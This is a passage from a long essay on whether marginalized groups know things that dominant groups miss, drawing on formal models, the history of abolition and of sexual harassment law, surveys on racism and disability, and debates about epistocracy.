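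The results also depend on who receives evidence from whom. When Wu made agents connect mainly with their own group, the marginalized agents still found the truth more often than the dominant agents, but they generally took longer if they had only as many connections as the dominant agents. When dominant agents merely discounted the marginalized agents' reports, both groups always ended up with the same belief, so the marginalized agents' only advantage was reaching the truth sooner. If marginalized agents receive none of the dominant group's evidence, the two groups become separate communities, and the smaller one may do worse.

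A group doesn't have to be oppressed to benefit in this way. Wu's second chapter applies the idea to industrial scientists, who read everyone else's research, keep their own secret, and gain an advantage for similar reasons. In a comment on a post by Wu in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman, whose earlier model Wu adapted, discussed how hard it is to work out when a network model applies to a particular social system. The benefits office seems to fit only partly, because claimants hear the officials' decisions but may never see the evidence behind them.

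### Paying not to know

Wu doesn't explain why the dominant agents ignore free evidence. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who always chooses the action with the highest expected value never has a reason to ignore it. Kinney and Bright argue in *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* that a rational person who dislikes risk sometimes has one.

They imagine John, a white man who can buy a train ticket for $50 or borrow his roommate's pass. If a conductor looks closely at the pass, John will have to pay a $250 fine. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that conductors favor white passengers. If they do, the risk of a close look is 10 percent, and if they don't, it is 50 percent. This makes the overall risk 42 percent, so the pass would cost him $105 on average, and he should buy a ticket. If he could find out about the conductors first, he would use the pass only if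 they were biased, at an average cost of $25. His expected cost would fall to

0.2 × $25 + 0.8 × $50 = $45,

so it would be worth paying up to $5 to find out.

To model risk aversion, Kinney and Bright use the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory. It starts from the worst possible outcome and then adds each possible improvement, but gives less than full weight to the probability of getting it. In the example, John squares these probabilities. If he finds out about the conductors, he has a 2 percent chance of paying $250, an 80 percent chance of paying $50 and an 18 percent chance of paying nothing. He values this at

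−250 + (0.98² × 200) + (0.18² × 50) = −56.30.

Buying a ticket without asking costs $50 for certain, so John would pay up to $6.30 not to know. He fears that if he learned of the bias, he would rely on it and get caught anyway. Kelly, a passenger of color, would buy a ticket in either case and loses nothing by finding out. John doesn't need to be hostile to anyone to prefer not knowing, and he might even actively oppose racism.

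In *Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance*, Yong (2024) replies that even within this framework the case for avoiding information is shaky, because it depends on how relevant a person expects the information to be, what they already think their options are worth, and their attitude to risk. A small change to John's case supports this. If bias cut the risk of a close look to 1 percent instead of 10, the same formula would give −48.84, and John, still just as risk-averse, would pay about a dollar to learn the truth.

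Kinney and Bright offer their model only as a possible explanation of elite ignorance. It requires, among other things, that members of elite groups overestimate their own chances of getting into trouble. Studies suggest that people who have never broken the law tend to do this, but Kinney and Bright know of none that tests whether the tendency is stronger in elite groups. They conclude that campaigns to inform the powerful may achieve little, and would prefer to reduce inequality directly. A panel could draw the more modest lesson that it would be unwise to let an official who would have to find the money for private booths decide whether to invite claimants, because he has something to lose by hearing from them.

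### Knowing when to ask

Officials may also fail to ask because they don't realize there is anything to ask about. Saint-Croix (2018), in *Non-Ideal Epistemology in a Social World*, distinguishes two ways of including people. Under opportunistic inclusion, a group consults them only when it believes they know something relevant that it can't learn otherwise. Under stable inclusion, they take part throughout. Opportunistic inclusion is less demanding, but it relies on the group to recognize when it needs help. A driver takes a squealing car to a mechanic, but may ignore a slight change in the sound of the engine that would have worried the mechanic more.

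In the panel example, five officials who think their errors are independent will put the probability that the counter is wrong at 0.12 and see no reason to call the claimant. If they share one blind spot, they should put it at 0.40. A panel that asks for help only when it feels unsure will therefore fail to ask in some of the cases where it most needs help.

Saint-Croix's formal model concerns what people take their evidence to support. For example, a Muslim woman in the United States may have learned that a certain look indicates prejudice. In the model, a person trusts several viewpoints, such as a friend, a religion or a standpoint, and each supports certain claims. She combines as many of these claims as she can without contradiction. If she can do this in several ways, she believes only what is true in all of them. Suppose one friend says you will like either *The Hobbit* or *1984* best,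 and another says either *1984* or *Jurassic Park*. You should believe that you will like *1984* best, although neither friend has said so.

If the panel's chair trusts both the official and the claimant, and they contradict each other about the counter, she has support for both verdicts and believes neither. The model has no probabilities, so it can't be used to work out which verdict is more likely to be right or whether five officials should count for more than one. The model is more useful for distinguishing between trusting a standpoint and occupying it. Saint-Croix imagines a college freshman from a conservative home who starts to trust feminist analysis. If the student just adds it to the viewpoints she already trusts, she will be undecided wherever it conflicts with what she learned at home. Saint-Croix thinks occupying a standpoint takes more than this. But if the student rules out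 every possibility that conflicts with the feminist analysis, she can no longer consider that it might be mistaken. Officials on a panel need only trust the claimant's standpoint, which means letting her testimony unsettle their view without adopting her standpoint.

### Any outsider, or a marginalized one

The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published the best-known mathematical argument for mixed groups in 2004. In their simulation, problem solvers look for the highest number on a long ring of random numbers. Each has a fixed search method, such as looking 2, 5 and 11 places ahead and moving whenever one of those numbers is higher. When one member of a team gets stuck, the next takes over from the same spot. Teams of randomly chosen solvers found higher numbers on average than teams of the solvers who did best alone. The best solvers tended to use similar methods,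 so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem. Roughly, it says that a large enough random team will almost certainly beat an equally large team of the best individuals if

- the problem is hard enough that no individual always finds the best answer;
- wherever a team might get stuck short of the best answer, somebody in the pool can find an improvement;
- the pool from which both teams come is very large.

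The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the result follows almost entirely from these assumptions. In a large enough pool, the best individuals are nearly identical, while a large random team will contain someone who can make the next improvement, because the second condition requires that such people exist. The philosopher Patrick Grim and colleagues later found that the simulation's result depends on how random the ring is. When neighboring numbers are similar, so that a method that works in one place tends to work elsewhere, teams of the best solvers can outperform random teams. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has nevertheless used the theorem to defend democracy against rule by experts.

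Diversity may still be useful despite these criticisms. If five officials share a blind spot, adding a sixth who shares it helps about as little as adding another copy of the best solver. But the theorem doesn't mention power or oppression, so a retired judge or a visitor from another country might get the panel unstuck just as well as the claimant.

Jeong (2024), in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, describes two main ways diversity can help a group. It can spread out people's biases so that no single bias produces a false consensus, and it can add to the information and assumptions the group can examine. A third suggestion is that mixed groups discuss things less complacently, though Jeong notes that some experiments found worse discussion in ethnically diverse groups. Jeong also divides the advantage thesis into a strong version, on which marginalization makes people better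 inquirers across a whole subject, and a weak version, on which it only helps them see some useful things that others miss. Jeong argues that the weak version is part of the case for diversity.

The panel example can separate the benefit of adding someone different from the benefit of adding a better judge. The table assumes that half of all practices are wrong, that the panel condemns a practice when the probability that the practice is wrong is above 0.5, and that the panel knows each judge's error rates.

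| Who joins the first official | Wrongs missed | Harmless practices condemned | Errors per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 10% | 35 |
| An official with the same blind spot | 60% | 10% | 35 |
| An equally accurate outsider with independent errors | 36% | 19% | 27.5 |
| The claimant, with 20% false alarms | 20% | 20% | 20 |
| The claimant, with 40% false alarms | 12% | 46% | 29 |

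With these numbers, half of the improvement from 35 errors to 20 comes from adding somebody different, and the other half comes from the claimant's better judgment. If her false alarms rise to 40 percent, the outsider is slightly more useful than she is, unless the panel thinks missing a wrong is worse than condemning a harmless practice. The table doesn't show which row describes real claimants.

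Jeong points out that the two arguments also have different practical weaknesses. If an employer favors marginalized applicants because they are likely to be better inquirers, critics can ask for a test that measures each applicant's ability directly. Such a test doesn't answer the argument that the group lacks a certain kind of member, because the person the group needs may not have the highest score.

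### What the models assume about moral truth

All the figures for the panel assume that the counter either is or isn't wrong, whatever the judges think. Otherwise it would make no sense to say that somebody catches 80 percent of wrongs. Wu's model also fixes the correct answer in advance, and everyone interprets the success or failure of an option in the same way. Wu admits that the agents share one "reality", whereas Black and white Americans, for example, encounter very different kinds of policing. Hong and Page assume more, since their solvers all use the same scale and always recognize a better answer when they reach it. Kinney and Bright need no moral truth for their main result, because the fact John avoids learning is about conductors.

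Someone who doubts that there are moral truths independent of what people think could still use the panel example. They might count a practice as wrong if people would condemn it after hearing all the facts and arguments. A judge's error rates would then measure how often his quick verdicts differ from the verdicts people would reach that way. But this definition depends heavily on who takes part in the discussion. If only officials do, and they can't see half of the wrongs from their position, the definition may leave those wrongs out.

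Disagreement about basic principles causes more trouble. Suppose the official thinks that a shorter queue justifies some embarrassment, and the claimant thinks that nobody should have to describe their debts in front of strangers. Even if both calculate correctly, each can end up with a low opinion of the other's judgment, because he counts many of her objections as false alarms and she counts many of his approvals as misses. They could still agree on how many people left the queue without applying, though the claimant may be the only one who knows to ask about this.

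## What history and surveys show about who recognizes a wrong

Modelers can stipulate which verdict is right, but nobody can do that for a real practice. The closest substitute is to study a practice that most people with power once accepted and almost everyone now condemns. Historians can find out who objected to it early and what changed other people's minds. Researchers can use surveys to do something similar for the present if there is an independent fact to score the answers against.

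### How Britain turned against the slave trade

In May 1787 twelve men in London founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. Nine of them were Quakers, according to the website History in Focus. Within a few years their supporters had sent Parliament a great many petitions and organized a boycott of slave-grown sugar. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) attributes abolition to both the persistence of activists in Britain and resistance by enslaved people across the Atlantic.

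The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses this history to argue that power biases the moral reasoning of the people who hold it. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* retells her opening example. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", had captained a slave ship. He was deeply religious but had no scruples about the slave trade, and he looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it. Anderson thinks people who can impose their demands on others find it very hard to distinguish what they want from what is right, and often distort the facts without noticing.

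Anderson's most instructive example is Condorcet, the French mathematician and abolitionist behind the jury theorem. In the Prindle Institute's podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she compares his views on women and slaves. He thought women should have equal rights immediately, because withholding them violated women's rights. He thought slavery also violated the slaves' rights, but he wanted to end it so gradually that most slaves would have waited decades for their freedom.

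Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* describes how Condorcet justified delaying emancipation. He imagined that people freed all at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their masters, whose rapes and murders he acknowledged, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. His different treatment of slaves and women doesn't prove bias, since he may have thought that freeing slaves was riskier than letting women vote. But his faith in the masters as teachers is hard to explain without bias, and he lived far from the people who could have corrected it.

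Anderson thinks that enslaved and free Black people corrected such mistakes through their actions as well as their words. Many of her examples come from the United States, where slaveholders argued at length that their slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. But slaves kept escaping north, and free workers weren't moving south in any numbers to be enslaved. Anyone could understand this evidence without deferring to the people who provided it. It concerned a non-moral fact, namely which of the two lives people would take great risks to get. Black soldiers likewise undermined the claim that Black people weren't fit for freedom.

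Black abolitionists also disagreed with white ones about what made slavery wrong. White abolitionists tended to object to its cruelty and the poverty it caused, and thought they owed slaves sympathy and protection. Black abolitionists demanded full political and legal rights. The difference matters because a kind master could remove the cruelty without freeing anyone. This disagreement is the best evidence in Anderson's account that Black abolitionists had an advantage beyond knowing the facts.

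The disagreement continued after emancipation. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) examines how freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms on which they would work. Tam explains that freed people who refused to work long hours were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. White observers took their refusal as a sign that they weren't ready for freedom. Whites who admired a man for being his own boss didn't notice that these farmers wanted the same thing.

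Anderson can draw a strong conclusion from all this partly because of her theory of right and wrong. She thinks moral principles are the ones people can accept together, so every escape and every tool broken by enslaved people counts directly against slavery. But slaveholders refused to accept abolition, and in the United States they fought a war to prevent it. If refusal alone were evidence, theirs would count too. Anderson would presumably answer that their refusal deserves less weight because they had unchecked power over the people they enslaved. She compares protest from below to the double-blind design of a drug trial, which makes a conclusion more reliable without guaranteeing that it is true.

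### Whether Britons needed to learn that slavery was wrong

Tam accepts that power can distort moral reasoning but denies that this explains British abolition. Enslaved people in the colonies were not equal participants in the campaign of 1787 to 1807, and most of the people who signed the petitions and gave up sugar were white Britons. Tam also argues that the British public already knew slavery was evil. Defenders of the trade mostly avoided the moral question and talked about prosperity. On Tam's account, abolitionists succeeded by persuading Britons that the trade dishonored their nation.

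Other historical work fits this account fairly well. Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* describes Protestants who rejected slavery on religious grounds long before a movement against it existed. Both these qualms and the suffering of enslaved people predated the campaign that began in 1787. *Making Sense of Moral Change*, by the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, attributes the campaign's timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath.

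If Tam is right, we learn little from the case about who recognized the wrong, because recognizing it wasn't the difficult part. But Tam also reports that most Britons regarded the trade as a necessary evil. Someone who holds that view has already weighed the slaves' suffering against national prosperity, perhaps badly. Testimony can change that judgment even if people had already noticed the wrong.

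Two formerly enslaved men in London, Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, supplied such testimony. They helped found the Sons of Africa, whose members wrote to newspapers and spoke in public. The London Museum's *One of London's most important abolitionists* notes that Equiano also appealed to self-interest, telling readers that ordinary commerce with Africa would enrich British manufacturers. Cugoano, who learned to read and write while working as a servant, called for the abolition of slavery itself in 1787, when the Society was campaigning only against the trade.

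By present standards, Cugoano was right about slavery 46 years before Parliament voted to abolish it. Granville Sharp, one of the Society's white founders, also wanted to attack slavery itself, and the Society chose the narrower aim of ending the slave trade partly because it looked winnable. Its choice therefore doesn't show that the white abolitionists had missed what Cugoano saw.

Equiano writes in his autobiography that in 1776, ten years after buying his own freedom, he helped an employer choose and buy slaves for a plantation in Central America. Having been a slave evidently did not make him an abolitionist straight away. The achievement thesis would lead us to expect this.

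### How sexual harassment got its name

Carmita Wood's case at Cornell is closer to the pattern that standpoint theorists describe, and the women involved left good records. *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (Baker, 2005) collects many of them. In the fall of 1974, Lin Farley, a former journalist, was teaching a course on women and work in the university's Human Affairs Program. She had found little research to assign, so she and her students talked about their own jobs. Each of them had quit or lost at least one job because of how men behaved toward her.

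Wood came to the program for help soon afterward. Farley and two colleagues, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné, then realized that every woman in the office had a similar story and had never told anyone. They considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before settling on "sexual harassment", as Blakemore recounts.

The term appeared in *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*, a press release of April 3, 1975 (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné 1975). In it, Wood called pinching, leering and immoral proposals "as intolerable as poor lighting, safety hazards or insufficient ventilation". This was a good argument because people already agreed that employers were responsible for bad ventilation, and Wood was asking them to apply the same principle to a case they had overlooked. A month later 275 women came to a meeting in Ithaca, where about 20 testified. Meyer and Sauvigné also commissioned a survey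 in which more than 75 percent of respondents said they had been harassed, though women who had been harassed were probably more likely to respond.

But some women had recognized the wrong before it had this name. Several had already sued after refusing their bosses' advances and losing their jobs. Between 1974 and 1976, six federal district courts issued opinions on such cases, and five ruled that the conduct was not sex discrimination. The earliest ruling, against Paulette Barnes, came in August 1974, before Farley's students had begun comparing their experiences.

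Judges had dismissed these cases by calling harassment a personal and isolated problem. They were factually wrong to call it isolated, and the meeting and the survey were evidence against that claim. But a survey alone could not settle whether a boss's advances were a personal matter or a form of discrimination, because the answer also depended on how to apply the concept of discrimination.

Three of the six plaintiffs were Black. Two of them, Barnes and Diane Williams, worked for federal agencies that dealt with race discrimination, and they thought of using the law on racial harassment in their own cases. Baker concludes that their awareness of racism helped them see what had happened to them as discrimination. That is plausible, but their jobs had also taught them some law, and six cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

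Appeals courts began to reverse these decisions in 1977. Spottswood Robinson, who wrote the influential opinion in favor of Barnes, was a Black man who had been a leader in the civil rights movement. He presumably did not know from experience what it was like to be a woman sexually harassed by her boss, but he knew a great deal about discrimination. His opinion suggests that someone can apply what he has learned from one kind of injustice to another, as Dular's argument requires, although a good judge without that history might have ruled the same way.

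Many activists in women's organizations at first thought harassment was unimportant, because they didn't know how common or damaging it was. Those who agreed that it was wrong disagreed about its causes. Farley blamed men's need to control women's labor, while Freada Klein, who had helped found a similar group in Massachusetts, criticized her for leaving out class and race. Narayan had warned that oppressed people may know their situation intimately without knowing what caused it, and Farley and Klein could not both have been right about the causes of harassment.

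### The causes we remember

In both cases, marginalized people identified a real wrong. In the panel example's terms, this is evidence about the share of wrongs a judge catches, but not about her false alarms. Histories of moral progress rarely mention campaigns that failed, or campaigns that succeeded and now look mistaken.

The American campaign against alcohol is an exception. Women who could not vote led much of it, and many knew how violent a drunken husband could be to his family. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. The women were right about the violence, but most people now reject their remedy. Members of a group also campaign against one another. In 1908, for example, British women founded a national league to oppose votes for women.

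A fairer test would begin with a complete list of complaints, such as every petition a legislature received from a marginalized group in a given year. Historians would compile the list without looking at what happened next, then compare these complaints with those of more powerful petitioners and ask how many of each now seem justified. But people who expected nobody to listen may not have petitioned at all.

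People with more power have also recognized wrongs early. Condorcet supported equal rights for women when few men did. The Quakers are harder to classify. Some were rich merchants, but Quakers could not sit in the House of Commons or take degrees at Oxford, because they refused to swear the required oaths. Their exclusion may have helped them see what was wrong with slavery. But Quakers had been outsiders from the beginning, and many owned or traded slaves for about a century before their own reformers persuaded them to stop.

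A reform doesn't always need protest by those it benefits. The British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, though cattle can't protest. Anderson is probably right that protest helps to correct the bias of the powerful, but it can't be the only thing that does.

Another problem is that we judge these campaigns by our present moral views. A Jamaican planter would have judged them very differently. We can reduce this problem by looking at which view people came to favor as they learned more. Newton came to condemn a trade he had practiced, and hardly anyone who escaped from slavery asked to return. This gives us some reason to trust the present view of slavery without assuming it is correct. For ongoing disputes, we don't yet know which view people will come to favor.

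### Surveys that have an answer key

Researchers today can avoid some of these problems by asking about documented facts. In *The Marley Hypothesis*, Nelson, Adams and Salter (2013) tested whether Black Americans see more racism in the present partly because they know more about racism in the past. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of “Post-Racial” Society and Other Denials of Racism May Reflect Ignorance*, the researchers asked 199 White and 74 Black students to mark statements about past racism as true or false. Some statements described documented events, and the researchers had invented the others to sound plausible.

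The invented statements make it possible to distinguish an ability to tell true statements from false ones from a readiness to believe stories about racism. The Black students accepted more of the true statements than the White students did, but no more of the false ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. This difference in knowledge statistically accounted for part of the difference in how much present-day racism the two groups perceived.

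However, the Black students attended two historically Black universities and the White students attended a university in the Midwest, so they may have taken different courses. Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues (2019), in *Ignoring History, Denying Racism*, found a similar gap among students at a single, racially diverse university. But Strickhouser, Zell and Harris (2018), in *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism*, tried twice to replicate the result in another region. The difference in knowledge they found was much smaller and not statistically significant, and it no longer explained why Black participants perceived more racism.

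Zell later compared White Republicans with White Democrats in *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022). Across two studies with 463 participants in all, the Republicans knew less about past racism. In *Perceptions of racism in voter suppression*, Rojas Melo Silva, Salter and Bonam (2025) gave 205 Black and White participants a test on the history of voting rights. Knowledge of that history helped to explain the racial difference in perceptions of racism only among people with a strong racial identity.

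These studies suggest that Black Americans sometimes know more about past racism, depending on the place and the people. This fits Dror's view that the advantage is contingent. On the history test, the 2013 study did not find that Black Americans were readier to believe in racism, which helps to answer the objection that such readiness is the only reason they see more of it.

In *Americans Misperceive Racial Economic Equality* (2017), Michael Kraus, Julian Rucker and Jennifer Richeson studied beliefs about the economic gap between Black and White Americans, which is harder to know from experience. Across four studies, they asked 1,377 Black and White Americans from the top and bottom of the income distribution to estimate, for example, how much an average Black family earned for every $100 an average White family earned, both at the time of the study and in the past. They then compared the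 answers with national statistics.

Participants overestimated current equality by about 25 percent on average, and both Black and White respondents overestimated how much progress the country had made. High-income White respondents tended to think the past had been more equal than it was, while Black respondents on average thought it had been less equal. Among Black participants, those with more racially diverse social networks overestimated current equality more.

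This last result suggests one reason experience can mislead people. A Black accountant whose friends are mostly White and Black professionals may judge their salaries accurately but misjudge the national average. The errors were even larger for wealth. In a nationally representative survey of 1,008 adults that Kraus, Richeson and colleagues published in 2019, respondents underestimated the 2016 wealth gap between Black and White families by about 80 percentage points. The epistemic advantage thesis is weakest for facts like these, which nobody can observe from any social location.

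### Judgments about racism that nobody can score

It is much harder to say how much racism there is. PsyPost's *Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism* (2022) reports that 74 percent of Biden supporters in a 2020 poll thought it was a lot harder to be Black than White, compared with 9 percent of Trump supporters. The two groups can hardly both be right, but no official statistic measures how hard it is to be Black.

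Experiments can show what changes such judgments. *On the Intentionality of Cultural Products* describes an experiment in which people saw displays for Black History Month. Those who saw displays typical of schools with mostly Black students later rated racism in American society at 4.13 on average, compared with 3.84 for people who saw displays typical of mostly White schools and 3.38 for a control group. Bonam and colleagues similarly found that White participants perceived more racism after a short lesson on the history of housing policy. Neither experiment showed whether the changed judgments were more accurate.

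Lessons about racism can also lead some people to perceive less of it. Rojas Melo Silva and colleagues taught some of the 243 participants in their second study about racism in past voting laws. Most people with a weak racial identity perceived more racism afterward, but White participants with a strong racial identity perceived less. Evidence from a marginalized group can therefore fail to persuade the people who most need it, though the researchers can't say how mistaken those people were.

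In *We cannot empathize with what we do not recognize*, about 195 White South Africans rated how much racism affected people. On average, they rated the impact of structural racism against Black people at 79 during apartheid and 38 today, and the impact of structural racism against White people today at 75. Such ratings have no exact right answer, but income, land ownership and unemployment figures would help to show which group is more affected today. Black South Africans remain much poorer on average, so the participants almost certainly put the two groups in the wrong order.

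The economists Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth asked Americans to estimate the results of a hiring experiment in which researchers had sent employers similar applications under typically Black or typically White names. The researchers had recorded the number of callbacks, so the estimates could be checked. Democrats and Republicans gave very different estimates. When Haaland and Roth told people the result, the two groups' beliefs about discrimination moved closer together, but their support for policies to help Black Americans did not converge as much. So people who agree about how much discrimination there is can still disagree about what anyone owes its victims.

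### How doctors and disabled people rate the same lives

The best measurements concern disability, because researchers have asked people with and without a disability similar questions for decades. For a 2021 paper, Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues surveyed 714 practicing US physicians. Of these, 82.4 percent thought people with a significant disability have a worse quality of life than nondisabled people. Only 40.7 percent were very confident that they could give patients with a disability the same quality of care as other patients, and 18.1 percent strongly agreed that the health care system often treats such patients unfairly.

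Disabled people often rate their lives more highly than outsiders expect. In a 1999 paper, the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger reported on interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 percent described their quality of life as good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox, because outsiders tend to assume that such lives are undesirable.

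These two results are compatible. The physicians compared disabled people with others, whereas Albrecht and Devlieger's interviewees described their own lives. More than half of a group can have a good life even if the group is worse off on average. Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 1994, when they asked 233 emergency care providers to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 percent thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92 percent of a group of people with such an injury were glad to be. If the providers meant their answers as predictions, this is a large error, and it is dangerous in people who treat patients just after an accident.

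Physicians may nevertheless be right about the average. The psychologist Richard Lucas used two large surveys, one German and one British, that had interviewed the same people every year, including 679 Germans and 272 Britons who became disabled during the study. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the survey and the severity of the disability, and recovered little over the following years. However, Lucas's figures don't separate the effect of the impairment from the effects of losing a job or living in an inaccessible building.

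Iezzoni's survey also asked physicians factual questions about the Americans with Disabilities Act, which requires doctors to make reasonable accommodations for disabled patients. When asked who decides what is reasonable, 71.2 percent answered incorrectly. A physician who doesn't know what the law requires is poorly placed to notice when a clinic breaks it. This ignorance could partly explain why so few physicians agreed that the system is unfair, although the survey can't establish that.

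### Putting a number on a state of health

Health economists can use a method called the time trade-off to put a number on how good or bad it is to live with a condition. If you would be equally happy with ten years on dialysis or six years in full health, dialysis has a value of 6/10, or 0.6, for you. Full health has a value of 1 and death a value of 0.

In 1978, David Sackett and George Torrance found that members of the public valued dialysis at 0.39 on average, while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. Later studies have found similar gaps for other conditions, but not for all. A 2006 review by Dolders and colleagues found no significant overall difference between patients' and the public's values, while a 2010 review by Peeters and Stiggelbout found that patients gave higher values.

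The choice of whom to ask affects which treatments look worthwhile. Suppose one treatment gives a dialysis patient ten more years of life on dialysis. With the patients' values, it is worth

10 × 0.56 = 5.6 healthy years,

but with the public's values it is worth only 3.9. Now suppose another treatment spares somebody ten years of dialysis by keeping their kidneys working. With the patients' values, it is worth

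10 × (1 − 0.56) = 4.4 healthy years,

but with the public's values it is worth 6.1. Listening to patients therefore makes keeping them alive look more valuable and curing them look less valuable.

In England, the body that decides which treatments the health service should pay for normally uses the public's values, since the public pays. Oregon did something similar when it ranked treatments for its Medicaid program, based partly on a telephone survey of residents. The survey only asked residents to imagine conditions that most of them had never had. In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan because it thought the ranking undervalued the lives of disabled people.

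### Insight or adaptation

Patients may give higher values because they know things other people don't, for example that someone on dialysis can still work and go on vacation. But they may also have adapted, which can mean different things. A man who loses his sight might learn to read Braille and take up the piano, and then his life really has improved. Or he might stop thinking about the things he used to enjoy, as in the earlier examples of adapted preferences. He might also use the scale differently, so that "good" now means good for a blind person.

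Jason Riis and colleagues had 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people record their mood on handheld computers at intervals throughout a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, though healthy people expected life on dialysis to feel much worse. People reporting how they feel at the moment have less room to reinterpret the scale than people summing up their whole lives, so reinterpretation is less likely to explain the result. But mood reports can't show whether a patient has found a good way to live or has given up wanting a better one.

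Patients who recover are especially informative, because they have experienced the condition and no longer live with it. Dylan Smith and colleagues compared people who had a colostomy, in which the bowel empties into a bag outside the body, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients valued life with a colostomy less than the current patients did. This looks like evidence for adaptation, since both groups had lived with a colostomy. However, the former patients may have misremembered the experience, or may have wanted to believe that the second operation had been worthwhile.

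Smith and colleagues then followed new patients for six months. Those with a permanent colostomy became more satisfied with their lives, but those who expected a reversal did not. Both groups were learning what living with a colostomy bag was like, so insight alone can't explain why only one group became happier. People seem to adapt more when they have no hope of getting their old life back. Surgeons hadn't assigned the two kinds of operation at random, though, and the patients probably differed in their illnesses too.

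A better study would need to measure knowledge and adaptation separately. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers recruit people soon after they become disabled, along with doctors and members of the public. They all predict specific things about the disabled participants' next two years, such as how often they will leave the house, see friends or be in pain.
2. The researchers record what happens and score the predictions. They repeat this for a second group of newly disabled people, to see whether those who have now lived with the disability for two years predict better than the doctors do.
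3. They show half of the public the results and then ask everyone to value the condition again. If the informed half moves toward the disabled participants' values, ignorance explains part of the gap.
4. They offer a random half of the disabled participants something that removes a barrier, such as an adapted car, and later ask both halves to rate the months before the offer.

If people who got the car now rate those earlier months much lower than people who didn't, they may have been resigned at the time to a limitation they could not imagine living without. But they may also have raised their standards, as someone who moves to a bigger apartment may come to find the old one cramped. Mood records from the earlier months would help distinguish these explanations. If people were often frustrated at the time but called their lives good, the later rating is probably more accurate. If they were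 content and busy, the car has changed what they expect, and their earlier rating deserves at least as much weight as the later one.

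## What a competence test leaves out

The psychologists who tested students on the history of racism used the scores to explain why people disagree about racism today. The political philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system in which political power depends on tested knowledge or competence, and would use test scores to decide who may vote. If marginalized people know things that others miss, such a test could exclude the voters most able to correct other people's mistakes.

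### Brennan's exam

Brennan's argument in *Against Democracy* (2016) starts with juries. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, retells it with five murder trials. One jury ignores the evidence, another reasons from conspiracy theories, and a third can't follow the case. A fourth convicts the defendant because he is Black or Jewish, and a fifth has taken bribes. Nobody should have to submit to such a jury, even if its verdict happens to be correct. Brennan then argues roughly as follows:

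1. Voters, like jurors, impose serious decisions on people who can't easily escape them.
2. People have a right to have competent bodies make such decisions, competently and in good faith.
3. Democracy has no value as a procedure that would justify keeping an incompetent electorate.
4. Most voters know little about politics, and some form of epistocracy would probably decide more competently.
5. So we should probably replace democracy with that form of epistocracy.

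The simplest form is an exam that people must pass to vote. Brennan suggests using the factual questions that political scientists ask American voters in election surveys, the US citizenship exam, or the high school Advanced Placement exams in economics and political science. He expected that if the United States adopted an exam he had designed, the people who passed would be disproportionately white, educated, employed men from the upper middle and upper classes. He doesn't think this would necessarily hurt everyone else. In his view, people who would fail may know which outcomes would serve them, but not which policies would produce those outcomes.

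Two of the five juries have moral faults, and an economics exam would not screen out bigots or people who take bribes. Kogelmann therefore thinks Brennan's own argument requires competent voters to know which policies are morally permissible and to be willing to vote accordingly.

### Faults that come with education

People object to the likely result of Brennan's exam for two reasons. One is that it is unfair for disadvantaged people to have less power, even if the decisions are no worse. The other, which David Estlund called the demographic objection, is that the decisions may well be worse because the people who pass share hidden faults.

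In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund directs the objection at John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He grants that education helps people rule wisely, and even assumes that educated voters mean well. But they may have some other trait that does more harm than their education does good. For example, if the people who sought education were more racist than others, their racism might cancel the benefit of their education.

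We could try to fix this by choosing a subset of educated voters that matches the population in race, class and gender. Estlund replies that the subset might still contain too many racists, which would be hard to test for. It might also have a fault that nobody has thought of. For example, he imagines that educated people are, for complicated reasons, more sexually frustrated than others and therefore rule with an irrational puritanism.

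Estlund doesn't have to show that any of this is true. He thinks rulers must be able to justify their power to everyone who has a reasonable objection, and that the history of such arrangements makes it reasonable to suspect a hidden fault. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan answers that universal suffrage is unjust too, because it violates people's right to a competent electorate. He considers restricting the vote the lesser injustice. This reply works only if the people who pass the test would decide better.

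Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, argue that we have no reason to expect people who pass a competence test to judge better than people who fail it. They compare political knowledge to statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins can still have a higher risk than people who don't, because people usually start taking them when their risk is already high. Suppose that studying economics raises anyone's chance of judging a welfare rule correctly by 10 percentage points. If the people who pass the test would have been right 50 percent of the time without studying, they are now right 60 percent of the time. If the people who fail are right 65 percent of the time, the test has selected the worse judges, even though studying made them better.

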